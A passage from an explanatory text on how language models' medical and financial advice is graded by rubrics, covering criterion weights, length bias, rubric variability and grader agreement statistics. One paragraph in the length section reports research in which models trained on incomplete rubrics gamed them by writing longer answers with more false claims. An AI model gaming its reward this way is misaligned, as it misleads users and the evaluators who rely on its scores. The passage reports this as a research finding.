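With five verdicts and φ = 0.2, this gives 1/1.8, or 0.56. During training, the method ignores a criterion if the probability that ρ is at least 0.5 is below 55%. The exceptions are criteria with a weight of 8 or more in either direction and those with too little evidence, which it always keeps.

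A small model, Qwen3-4B, reached 49.7% on HealthBench with this filter and 46.2% without it. Removing the same number of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1%, so the benefit came from which criteria the method removed. Experts who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred the filtered version in 79 of 100 PRBench comparisons and the unfiltered one in 18. Their preference matters more than the scores because it doesn't depend on a rubric.

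Stable verdicts can still be wrong. When the researchers made the judge always choose its most likely output, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. For Owen, "States in pounds what the user gains in a year" is a very stable criterion, so a filter of this kind would tend to keep it whenever answers differ on it, even if he doesn't need the figure.

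### Vague words

Some criteria are unstable because their wording is imprecise. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) gives the example "appropriately recommends urgent care". One grader might accept "see a doctor if it gets worse", while another might require "go to hospital today". Both have followed the rubric, but the person or model applying it, rather than the person who wrote it, has decided what the patient needed.

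Aich and colleagues recommend tying such words to something a grader can check, for example a threshold, a list of required elements, or examples of what counts. "Recommends an appropriate reserve" could become "Recommends keeping at least £1,000 in cash". That is much easier to mark, but it fails an answer that suggests £900 for good reasons. Aich and colleagues list this opposite fault too, and call it rigidity. A wording such as "Recommends a reserve that would cover the user's rent while he cannot work" avoids both problems, provided the grader knows what the rent is. (The section on questions with several good answers looks at rubrics that favour only one of them.)

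Dhole and colleagues made criteria fully precise by having language models turn them into computer programs. The programs do not need a judge, and they always give the same score to the same answer. The researchers tested how often the programs gave the better of two answers a higher score. On a set of arguments, the best program was right 91% of the time, compared with 76% for a small LLM judge using the original criteria. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, making the criteria exact barely helped. The program was right 53% of the time and the judge 52%, hardly better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 without any rubric was right 64% of the time. The experiment used general criteria for the whole test set, so HealthBench's own rubrics for individual conversations might have done better.

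Unlike a weighted list, a program can make one criterion depend on another. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a program can switch to separate rules that reward other antibiotics and penalise amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. An allergy is a hard constraint, a requirement that an answer either satisfies or violates. In a weighted sum, an answer that recommends amoxicillin loses at most 10 points, which it can make up elsewhere by being well organised.

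### Where the weights come from

PRBench's levels give authors some guidance about weights, but each level covers a wide range. In Owen's rubric, an author could keep all four criteria at the same levels and still choose different numbers. With weights of 8, 7, 4 and −10, the reply scores 2/19, or 0.11. With 10, 4, 7 and −8, it scores 9/21, or 0.43. Two authors who assign every criterion the same level can therefore produce scores that differ by 0.32 for the same reply.

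Experts may also disagree about which criteria matter most. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with votes on which criteria were essential, cast by a panel of five expert characters played by GPT-5.5. On average the weights and votes agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.2. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, higher weights tended to go to criteria the panel considered less essential. Some of these disagreements may be the model's mistakes. The rubrics came from office work and computer tasks, not personal advice.

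The same study calculated how much of the score an answer can keep if it fails one essential criterion but meets all the others. The average of the worst cases for each rubric was 95%. A high figure is almost inevitable when a rubric has many criteria, because if 20 criteria have equal weights, failing one loses only 5% of the score, however dangerous the failure is.

Equal weights are the simplest alternative. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use them for 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each, and acknowledge that this ignores how severe an error is. To avoid rewarding answers that pick up a few scattered points, they give no credit for meeting fewer than 10 criteria. An answer that meets s criteria, where s is at least 10, scores (s − 9)/21, so meeting 10 earns 5% and meeting 20 earns 52%. Eleven leading models of early 2026 met 40% to 52% of the criteria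 on average, but scored 18% to 33% by this rule. An answer can still meet 25 criteria and fail the one that matters, so the threshold doesn't solve the allergy problem.

### Credit for length

Most criteria in a typical rubric reward an answer for mentioning something, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. Extra material doesn't lower the score unless it triggers a penalty. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by asking two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for the first model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the second, and both models' scores also rose. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question and found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places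 higher on average and also had a higher rubric score.

Those results do not show that the judges rewarded length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question also scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two groups of answers averaging about 230 and 520 characters scored almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. The researchers attribute the correlation to coverage, since an answer that covers more of the criteria earns a higher score and tends to be longer. The PRBench results are consistent with this, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models wrote answers nearly twice as long as those of the best models but scored lower.

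But covering more points can make advice less useful. A reply that lists twelve considerations might meet every criterion without helping Owen decide what to do with his £1,500. It would still get full marks unless the rubric penalises replies that make the main point hard to find.

Training makes this worse if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on such rubrics wrote longer and longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. A more accurate judge reduced marking errors but could not make up for penalties missing from the rubric. Training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on health rubrics shortened the average answer from 683 tokens (words or parts of words) to 364, and training on rubrics written by human experts shortened it to 425.

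Some tests subtract points for length. According to *MDIA* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, deducts 0.0000294 for every character beyond 2,000, so a 5,000-character answer loses about 0.09. In 525 cases, the MDIA system scored 0.47 on average with answers below 2,000 characters and 0.71 with answers of 4,000 to 5,000, so the deduction did not cancel the advantage of longer answers. A larger deduction would, but it would also lower the scores of answers that are long because the case is complicated.

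### General criteria and particular people

"Advises keeping an emergency reserve" is a sensible criterion for most people with card debt. For Ruth it would reward caution she doesn't need, and for Owen it would give full credit to a reserve of £100. An author can write general criteria once and use them for thousands of questions, but they reward advice suited to an average user.

Rubrics written for individual cases do better than general ones, at least in principle. In ClinConsensus, about 42% of the criteria occur in only one case, and many name a particular drug, dose or test result. The rest include general points on communication and safety that recur across cases. Shah and colleagues cite an emergency department where doctors hardly agreed with each other when using a general nine-item scale for medical notes.

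A rubric can be specific to a question without being specific to the person asking it. PRBench bases its criteria on the facts in the conversation, so Ruth and Owen would get the same rubric if they sent the same words. Writing the criteria after seeing a user's profile solves this for the facts in the profile, but not for what the user would like from an answer. One option for that is to let users write the criteria themselves (see the section on preferences and personal fit).

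### Two rubrics for the same question

PRBench has one rubric per task, so nobody can tell from its scores how much they depend on who wrote the rubric. The clearest measurement of this dependence comes from programming. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had a language model read a software project and write a weighted rubric for a proposed change to the code. They did this three times for each of 100 tasks, with the same model and instructions, and scored the same changes against all three rubrics.

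Rewriting the rubric moved scores about four times as much as repeating the marking with the same rubric. The standard deviation of a task's scores was 0.081 between rubrics, compared with 0.020 when the judge marked the same changes repeatedly with one rubric. Switching rubrics raised or lowered the score for the same piece of work by 0.11 on average, and it often altered the ranking of the changes within a task.

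These were coding tasks with machine-written rubrics, and the numbers may not carry over to advice. Human rubric authors differ in training and outlook, which would probably increase the variation, though careful rules and reviews might reduce it. The variation also has less effect on the average score of a large test. If it were independent from task to task, a standard deviation of 0.08 per task would fall to 0.08/√300, or about 0.005, for the average over 300 tasks. Averaging wouldn't reduce an error that all the authors made, such as forgetting about emergencies.

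In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested clinician-written rubrics for Hyperscribe, a system that listens to a medical appointment and updates the patient's record. Two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 encounters, 736 of them real. Before writing a rubric, a clinician compared three to five notes on the encounter and chose the best and the worst. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three rounds of marking was higher than the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some may have failed because the notes were too similar, since one reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

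OpenAI's o3 model also wrote a rubric for each encounter, without having to pass this test. The researchers then used all the rubrics to rank ten notes per encounter from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table shows the range of medians across versions.

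| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

Clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's on the earlier notes, but on the later notes, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did. A rubric from o3 cost about $0.02, compared with $29.50 for one from a clinician.

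Much of the convergence comes from a fall in agreement between clinicians' rubrics. The later notes had a median score of about 95%, up from 84%, and a quarter of them scored 100%. Ranking ten nearly perfect notes is hard. Shah and colleagues think that o3's rubrics also improved, because their agreement with clinicians held steady or rose. But o3 wrote only one rubric per encounter, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed between versions, and the rise must have something to do with the notes.

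The study's cost results are encouraging for personal advice, but they provide little evidence about quality. The rubrics checked whether a note recorded an appointment faithfully, which is easier to specify than whether advice is good for the patient. Shah and colleagues also point out that two rubrics can rank notes similarly while rewarding different things. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the work and employs several of the researchers.

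### Checklists and overall judgement

Medical schools had a similar argument decades earlier. In one common type of exam, a student interviews an actor playing a patient, and an examiner either ticks off items on a checklist or gives a global rating of how well the student did overall. Checklists seemed fairer because they left less to the examiner's opinion.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, used both checklists and global ratings to score 14 students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced ones. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that a student works through every question on the standard list, while an experienced doctor quickly forms an idea of what is wrong and asks only the questions that would confirm it or rule it out. Each skipped question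 counts as an omission on the checklist.

Those who favour checklists reply that this is an argument against bad checklists, since an author can leave out routine questions and keep the ones that separate safe care from unsafe care. A checklist also shows a student exactly what to improve, and the examiner using it doesn't have to be an expert and is less likely to be swayed by a confident manner. Ilgen and colleagues (2015) found some support for this view in a review of 45 studies of simulated medical tasks. Examiners agreed with each other about as well when they used checklists as when they used global ratings, and checklists distinguished between levels of training better than earlier critics had suggested. Global ratings were more consistent across tasks, and the reviewers thought they might better capture the subtler parts of expertise.

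The doctors in ClinConsensus may have run into the same problem. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked them. On average the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%, and the researchers based their threshold of 10 on this result. The models did better on the full set, even though their judge, GPT-5.1, was strict. The models may have given better advice, or the doctors may have written what they thought the patient needed and stopped, as experienced doctors do in exams. We can't tell from this comparison, because the doctors and the models had different graders, and most of the doctors who wrote or marked answers were still in training.

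Shah and colleagues' acceptance test is one way to combine the two methods. The clinician judges which note is better overall, and the rubric has to reproduce that judgement before anyone relies on its scores. In Owen's case, an adviser who knew his circumstances would pick the better of two replies. If the rubric instead ranked the "card first" reply higher, its author would have to revise it.

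## How much graders agree, and why they disagree

Testing Owen's rubric against an adviser's choice makes that adviser's judgement the standard. A second adviser who knows Owen equally well might prefer the other reply. Anyone who relies on expert marks therefore needs to know how often experts agree and why they disagree.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. It can be fairly high even if neither grader reads the answers. If each grader passes 80% of answers at random, they will both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they will agree on 68%.

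Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

The bottom of the fraction is the room for agreement above chance, and the top is how much of that room the graders filled.

Suppose two financial advisers each mark the same 100 answers about debt and savings as pass or fail, and they agree on 80. The table shows two ways this could happen.

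| Answers each adviser passes | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68 | (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50 | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 |

The first pair has a lower kappa because they passed most of the answers, and this is fair if the purpose of grading is to catch harmful advice. Each adviser in that pair failed 20 answers, but only 10 answers got a fail from both. In the second pair, each adviser failed 50 answers, and 40 got a fail from both. The first pair is therefore much less dependable for catching harmful advice.

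Published figures can diverge in the same way. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, evaluators judged whether models' advice on managing blood-thinning drugs around surgery was clinically applicable. They agreed on 95% of ChatGPT's answers and 93% of Qwen's, yet kappa was slightly lower for ChatGPT (0.857 against 0.861). By the kappa formula, these figures imply chance agreement of about 65% for ChatGPT and 50% for Qwen, so verdicts on ChatGPT must have been more one-sided.

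When almost every answer gets the same mark, kappa can be undefined or change sharply with a single rating. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* covers 120 chatbot replies about complications of wisdom tooth surgery. Two evaluators put every reply in the same category for diagnosis, so their actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance were both 100%. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Both evaluators also flagged the same single reply as containing a harmful recommendation. If one of them had missed it, they would still have agreed on 119 of the 120 replies (99.2%), but kappa would have fallen from 1 to 0.

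Two variants of kappa are common in this research. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two graders. Weighted kappa is for scales such as 1 to 5, and gives partial credit when graders' scores are close. In the study of blood-thinning drugs, the lowest kappa was for DeepSeek's advice on the type of anaesthesia. It was 0.393 without weights and 0.627 with them, which suggests that many of the disagreements were small.

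### Telling similar answers apart

For ratings on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation instead. In its basic form,

ICC = signal / (signal + noise),

where the signal is the variance in the quality of the answers and the noise is the variance that the graders add. Variance is the standard deviation squared. In the version that the studies below use, noise includes random error and also the effect of one grader being stricter than another.

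Suppose the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of one point and the advisers' errors have a standard deviation of half a point. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. A year later, the same advisers grade a better model whose answers are nearly all good, and quality has a standard deviation of only a quarter of a point. The ICC falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.20 because the answers differ much less in quality, even though the advisers' errors are no larger.

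*Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) found high average scores but low agreement among clinicians rating advice for women who had recently given birth. Three clinicians, each with over 15 years' experience, practised on sample answers and then rated replies collected from ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 in May and June 2026. In one part of the study, each model answered 30 standardised questions, based on clinical guidelines, three times. ChatGPT averaged 4.00 out of 5 for correctness and 4.24 for safety, while DeepSeek averaged 3.88 and 4.48. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for the clinicians' combined ratings was 0.435 for correctness and 0.406 for safety, both below the 0.50 threshold under which agreement is, by a common convention, poor.

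The clinicians agreed far better when they rated answers to questions that 120 women had asked after giving birth, with an ICC of 0.895 for both correctness and safety. ChatGPT averaged 4.75 for correctness and 4.90 for safety, while DeepSeek averaged 3.35 for both, so the clinicians had a much larger difference to detect. They also rated each woman's three related answers together, which gave them more text to judge for each score.

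Judging by the published means and standard deviations, about 70% of the variation in the correctness scores came from the difference between the two models. The high ICC is therefore good evidence that the clinicians could tell the two models' answers apart on quality, but weaker evidence that they could tell a correct DeepSeek answer from an incorrect one.

DeepSeek had a statistically significant lead on safety in the standardised questions, but ChatGPT was well ahead on the women's own questions, so the standardised questions alone don't show that DeepSeek is the safer model. Zhao and colleagues sensibly treat the results with poor agreement as exploratory.

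Low agreement about individual answers doesn't always spoil a comparison of models, because errors on single answers partly cancel out over a whole test. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, the ICC for three raters combined was between 0.55 and 0.65 for empathy, comprehensiveness and patient-centredness. Yet on the English answers, each rater's own marks put the three models in the same order for empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation. Personalisation had the lowest ICC, at 0.45, which is a concern for anyone grading personal advice because it is the quality closest to whether an answer fits the user.

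### Adding more graders

Averaging several graders' marks reduces the noise. The formula that the RAR² researchers applied to repeated verdicts by one LLM judge, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts by how much. If one grader's ICC is r, the ICC for the average of k graders is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, asked five clinicians to rate 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. The ICC for accuracy was 0.647 for a single clinician. For the average of five, the formula gives

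5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588 = 0.902,

which is the figure in the study. The table compares this with the safety ratings for the standardised postpartum questions, where a single clinician's ICC was 0.186.

| Number of graders | Accuracy, kidney disease | Safety, standardised postpartum questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

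Each extra grader helps less than the one before. Five graders are enough to reach 0.90 for the kidney answers, but the postpartum ratings would need about 40. Choosing harder questions, on which the models' answers differ more, would probably take less work than adding graders.

How well graders agree on a quality also varies from study to study. Yu and colleagues, who studied answers on kidney disease, report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854 for whether an answer was safe. *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* reports a kappa of 0.581 for the same kind of judgement, made by five raters on 300 answers about diabetic eye disease. For accuracy, however, agreement was higher in the eye disease study, with a single-rater ICC of 0.837 compared with 0.647 for kidney disease. Part of the gap in kappa could come from different shares of unsafe answers.

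Averaging graders' marks reduces only the errors that differ from grader to grader. Each mark can be treated as the sum of the answer's true quality, an error that all the graders share, and an error specific to that grader. Averaging k marks divides the variance of the individual errors by k, if they are independent, but leaves the shared error unchanged. For example, if five advisers all picture a client with a steady income, they may each rate the "card first" reply to Owen two points too high. Their average would then also be two points too high, and it would stay that way with 500 such advisers.

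Graders can raise the ICC by making the same error. If all five advisers overrate answers that sound confident, those answers get consistently higher marks than hesitant ones, and the formula treats the gap as a difference in quality. The ICC therefore measures differences that graders agree on, whether or not the answers really differ in quality.

Training graders together may reduce individual errors but create shared ones. The clinicians in the kidney study attended a 90-minute session, discussed 30 practice answers, and worked from a list of each question's essential points, drawn mainly from clinical guidelines. This probably made their marks more consistent, although the study had no untrained group for comparison. If a list left out something important, it would have misled all five clinicians.

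A panel of similar people can also share an outlook. The clinicians in the postpartum study rated DeepSeek's answers to the women's questions more readable than ChatGPT's (4.60 against 4.02), but the women found the two about equally easy to understand (4.00 and 4.03). Adding more clinicians to the panel would not have revealed this difference.

### The physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, enough for Borgohain and Mariathas to study where disagreement comes from. The physicians applied only 34 criteria across many conversations. They marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

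Those two figures allow a rough estimate of kappa. If every case had two graders who each passed 77% of cases, chance agreement would be 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.65. Raw agreement was 77.5%, so kappa would be about 0.36, close to the value for the first pair of advisers in the earlier table.

Doctors also disagree this much when making diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement on breast biopsies overall and 48% on borderline ones. In trials of American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28.

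To find the sources of the variation, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variance in the marks into three parts:

- The physician who gave the mark accounts for 2.4%.
- The criterion accounts for 15.8%.
- The remaining 81.8%, called the residual, depends on neither alone.

They interpret these shares with terms from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about inconsistency in professional judgement. Level noise arises when one grader is stricter overall than another. Pattern noise arises when graders react differently to particular cases. For example, an adviser who once fell behind on the rent might be lenient in general but severe on any answer that leaves a client without cash. Occasion noise arises when a grader judges the same answer differently at different times, such as passing it on Monday and failing it on Friday.

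Level noise is small, at 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Dropping a few harsh graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

The 15.8% mostly reflects differences in how hard the criteria are to meet, which can exist even when two physicians agree perfectly. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method.

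They read the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but this overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also contains real differences between responses, including those that both physicians noticed. The kappa of 0.36 allows a rough correction, because with two similar graders it estimates the share of the variance they have in common, here 36%. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 points. The other 20 or so come from differences between cases that physicians agreed about, which leaves roughly 60 of the residual's 81.8 points as noise, still by far the largest part of the variance.

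Nobody can yet divide those 60 points between pattern and occasion noise, because no physician marked the same case twice. If physicians hold stable but different views about particular cases, a test-maker could ask for their reasons and perhaps add a missing fact or rewrite a criterion. But the only remedy for physicians changing their own minds from week to week is to average more marks. A pathology study suggests that occasion noise could be large, since pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice agreed with themselves only 53% of the time.

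### Borderline answers

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases physicians will disagree on, but most of the obvious candidates did not. Disagreement did not differ reliably between any two medical specialties. Physicians agreed no better on cases in what appeared to be their own specialty, though the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they marked. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a program using features such as response length and the criterion's wording could identify the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

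Graders disagreed slightly more on criteria with wording that calls for a value judgement, which the previous section criticised, but such wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. This is a weak test of whether clearer wording helps, because there were only 34 criteria, most of them contained such wording, and the three language models that classified them often disagreed about which did.

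The quality of the response was a better predictor of disagreement, which is low when a response is clearly bad or clearly good and high in between. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians who passed a response. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the lowest group, where fewer than half the marks were passes, and on 1.9% of cases where more than 94% were passes. These rates show the drop for good responses more clearly than the drop for bad ones.

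Part of this curve follows from arithmetic. If two physicians mark a case and only one passes it, the pass rate is 50%, so cases in the middle of the scale are necessarily disputed. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that excluded the case in question. The relationship remained but was much weaker, explaining about 3% of the variation in disagreement, down from about 8%.

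The pattern makes sense for advice. Two advisers would probably both fail a reply that told Owen to borrow more on his card and gamble the money, and both pass one that kept back enough for his rent. They are more likely to disagree about a reply that recommends the card but mentions in passing that some people like to keep a cash reserve. As models improve and the worst replies disappear, borderline replies will affect the models' scores more.

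### Missing facts and unsettled evidence

Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement in 8,526 HealthBench cases, using existing labels from a separate group of physicians that marked whether the uncertainty in a conversation was reducible or irreducible. Uncertainty is reducible if more information about the case would remove it, as when someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe for them without mentioning their kidney disease. It is irreducible if it would remain even with full information, for example when trials have not settled which of two treatments works better.

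| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while irreducible uncertainty made almost no difference. In a second set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation lacked enough context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%).

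Physicians agreed well even when medicine had no settled answer, probably because they were marking the response rather than choosing the treatment. If the evidence is unsettled, a good response can explain that, and two physicians who favour different treatments can both see whether it did. But when a fact is missing, each physician may imagine a different patient, like the two advisers who pictured Ruth and Owen and disagreed about every answer.

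These are correlations. The conversations with missing facts may differ from the rest in other ways, and the physicians may have marked them against different criteria. Nobody supplied the missing facts and asked the physicians to mark the cases again. Malaviya and colleagues did supply context in their experiment on general questions, and agreement between human graders rose, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that missing facts cause some disagreement.

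The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, about as much as the quality of the response does, so they don't show that missing facts cause most of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of it would remain even if test-makers supplied the missing facts. The figure may be low partly because the labels describe whole conversations, while a missing fact can matter for one criterion and be irrelevant to the next.

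The small number of graders also lowers the figure, since 94.1% of cases had exactly two. If half of all physicians would pass a certain response, two chosen at random will agree about it half the time, and the case will then look undisputed in the data. Even someone who knew exactly how divided physicians were on every case could not predict which pairs would happen to disagree.

A low share of explained variation can also hide a useful effect. If disagreement in the cases with reducible uncertainty fell from 28.0% to the 13.2% seen in cases without any, the rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. That is a reduction of almost a third, assuming the missing facts cause the disagreement. Adding a missing fact, such as a line about the patient's kidneys, is also much easier for a test-maker than recruiting more physicians.

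### Emotional conversations

Personal advice often involves distress as well as facts, and graders may find it harder to judge what an upset person needs. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between language models and 11 American adults on subjects such as money, family and romantic relationships. The participants themselves set the standard by recording how they felt, how the model behaved and which replies they preferred.

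In a small pilot, three other people read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers. They agreed with each other moderately well on yes-or-no questions about how the participant wanted the model to behave, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. They agreed much less about which of two replies the participant would prefer, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. One pair agreed no more than would be expected by chance.

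The three also differed in how often they were right about these preferences. One matched the participants' choices 72% of the time, another 63%, and the third 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Averaging their predictions would have mixed the first's fairly good ones with the third's, which were no better than chance. Lubrano and colleagues could tell how accurate each one was because the participants had recorded their own preferences, a check that most panels grading advice lack.

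One of the three annotators had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he matched 80.5% of his original yes-or-no answers but only 60% of his original preferences between replies. He also changed his rating of how well the conversation had suited him. This is rare direct evidence of occasion noise, though it comes from one man and one conversation. It suggests that some disagreement would remain even if every grader knew everything about the user, because users are not fully consistent about what they want.

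The pilot is too small to show that emotional conversations are harder to grade than medical ones. Its kappas for yes-or-no questions are, if anything, slightly higher than the estimate for HealthBench. Agreement differs more between describing the behaviour a person wants and choosing the reply they would like best.

### What studies report

Many studies of health advice from language models rely on small panels of graders. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published between 2023 and July 2025 in which people graded models' answers. Their figures add up to 22 studies with one or two graders, 25 with three to five, 21 with six or more, and three that did not describe the panel clearly. The most common limitation reported in these studies was the subjectivity of human grading.

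The studies also defined their measures differently. Some used "usefulness" to mean relevance, others used it to mean completeness or clarity, and five did not define their measures. Graders without a definition have to supply their own, which is likely to create pattern noise. Yang and colleagues also point out that clinicians sometimes rated qualities such as empathy and ease of understanding, which patients may be better placed to judge.

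Yang and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the trustworthiness of the models' answers, and they did not count how many studies measured agreement between graders. An older review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), lists the statistics that 142 studies used most. Five studies used Cohen's kappa and three used the ICC, both measures of agreement, so at most eight, or about 6%, used either. A few others may have reported raw agreement or a less common statistic.

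Tam and colleagues also found that only 41 of the studies (29%) reported that graders did not know who or what had written the answers, while 80 did not report whether graders knew. Graders who know that an answer came from a famous model may all be biased in the same direction, which would make them agree more but mark less accurately. In studies of tools that help clinicians make decisions, the median number of graders was two, the lowest of any application. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified graders are hard to find and expensive.

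Recent studies, such as those on postpartum care and kidney disease, report agreement in much more detail, with separate figures for each quality, and for a single grader and the whole panel. To interpret such figures, a reader needs at least the raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure such as kappa, the pass rate, the number of graders and the number of cases. For ratings on a scale, the ICC can replace kappa, and the spread of the scores can replace the pass rate.

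A chance-corrected agreement figure is hard to interpret alone. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, experts rated answers about pregnancy and contraception for women with rheumatic diseases, and Fleiss' kappa for the safety of Gemini's answers was 0.049. The experts may have had no common idea of what was safe, or they may have given nearly all the answers high marks and differed only over the few exceptions. Raw agreement and the spread of marks would distinguish the two.

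A panel's average score is more reliable than one grader's score. The kidney study's ICC of 0.902 for accuracy is for the average of five clinicians' scores. A hospital that used the same method with only one clinician grading should expect an ICC closer to 0.647.

The fewer the cases, the more kappa can vary by chance. The first pair of advisers had a kappa of 0.375. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, and with 1,000 it would run from about 0.30 to 0.45. The second pair's kappa of 0.60 falls inside the wider interval, so 100 answers are too few to show that one pair agrees better than the other.

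## Questions with several good answers

Even a precise kappa does not show whether two graders should have agreed. When they disagree, one may have made a mistake, or both may be right because the question has more than one good answer. A test-maker will penalise good advice by treating every disagreement as an error, and will reward mistakes by accepting any answer an expert gave.

### Four kinds of split vote

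Suppose ten experts compare two replies to the same user and vote six to four. Missing facts, which earlier sections covered, could explain the split. There are four other common explanations:

- The replies are equally good for this user. A woman owes the same amount on two cards that both charge 24%. Whichever she clears first, she pays the same interest.
- The replies are good under different values. A man of 84 with advanced cancer can have chemotherapy, which may give him a few more months, or go home with good pain relief. Doctors who agree on every medical fact can still weigh time against comfort differently.
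- The evidence does not settle the matter. A couple can fix their mortgage rate for two years or for five. The cheaper choice depends on future interest rates, which nobody can forecast reliably.
- Some of the experts are wrong. An adviser misreads a card's interest rate as 2.4% instead of 24%, and so prefers the reply that says to leave the debt alone.

The votes split six to four in every case, but follow-up questions can often distinguish the cases. If the experts judge whether each reply is acceptable instead of which is better, those advising the woman with two cards should accept both. Doctors who learn what the man of 84 wants will probably agree on a recommendation. The adviser who misread the interest rate will change his vote when someone points to the figure.

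The mortgage advisers may never agree on two years or five. They could still agree that a reply is good if it explains the risk of each, just as the HealthBench physicians mostly agreed on their marks when the only uncertainty was irreducible. (Differences of taste, such as whether a user likes blunt replies, belong to the section on preferences and personal fit.)

### How a rubric can punish a good answer

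Ruth has put her £1,500 towards the card and still owes £1,500, which she wants to clear within a year. She could move the debt to a card that charges a 3% fee, or £45, and no interest for 12 months. Or she could pay it off with a credit union loan at 6%, which would cost about £49 in interest. Either way she repays about £129 a month, and she needs only one of the two plans.

A careful author who knows about both plans writes five one-point criteria for each. The new card criteria include stating the fee and the date when interest starts. The loan criteria include stating the total interest and whether Ruth can repay early.

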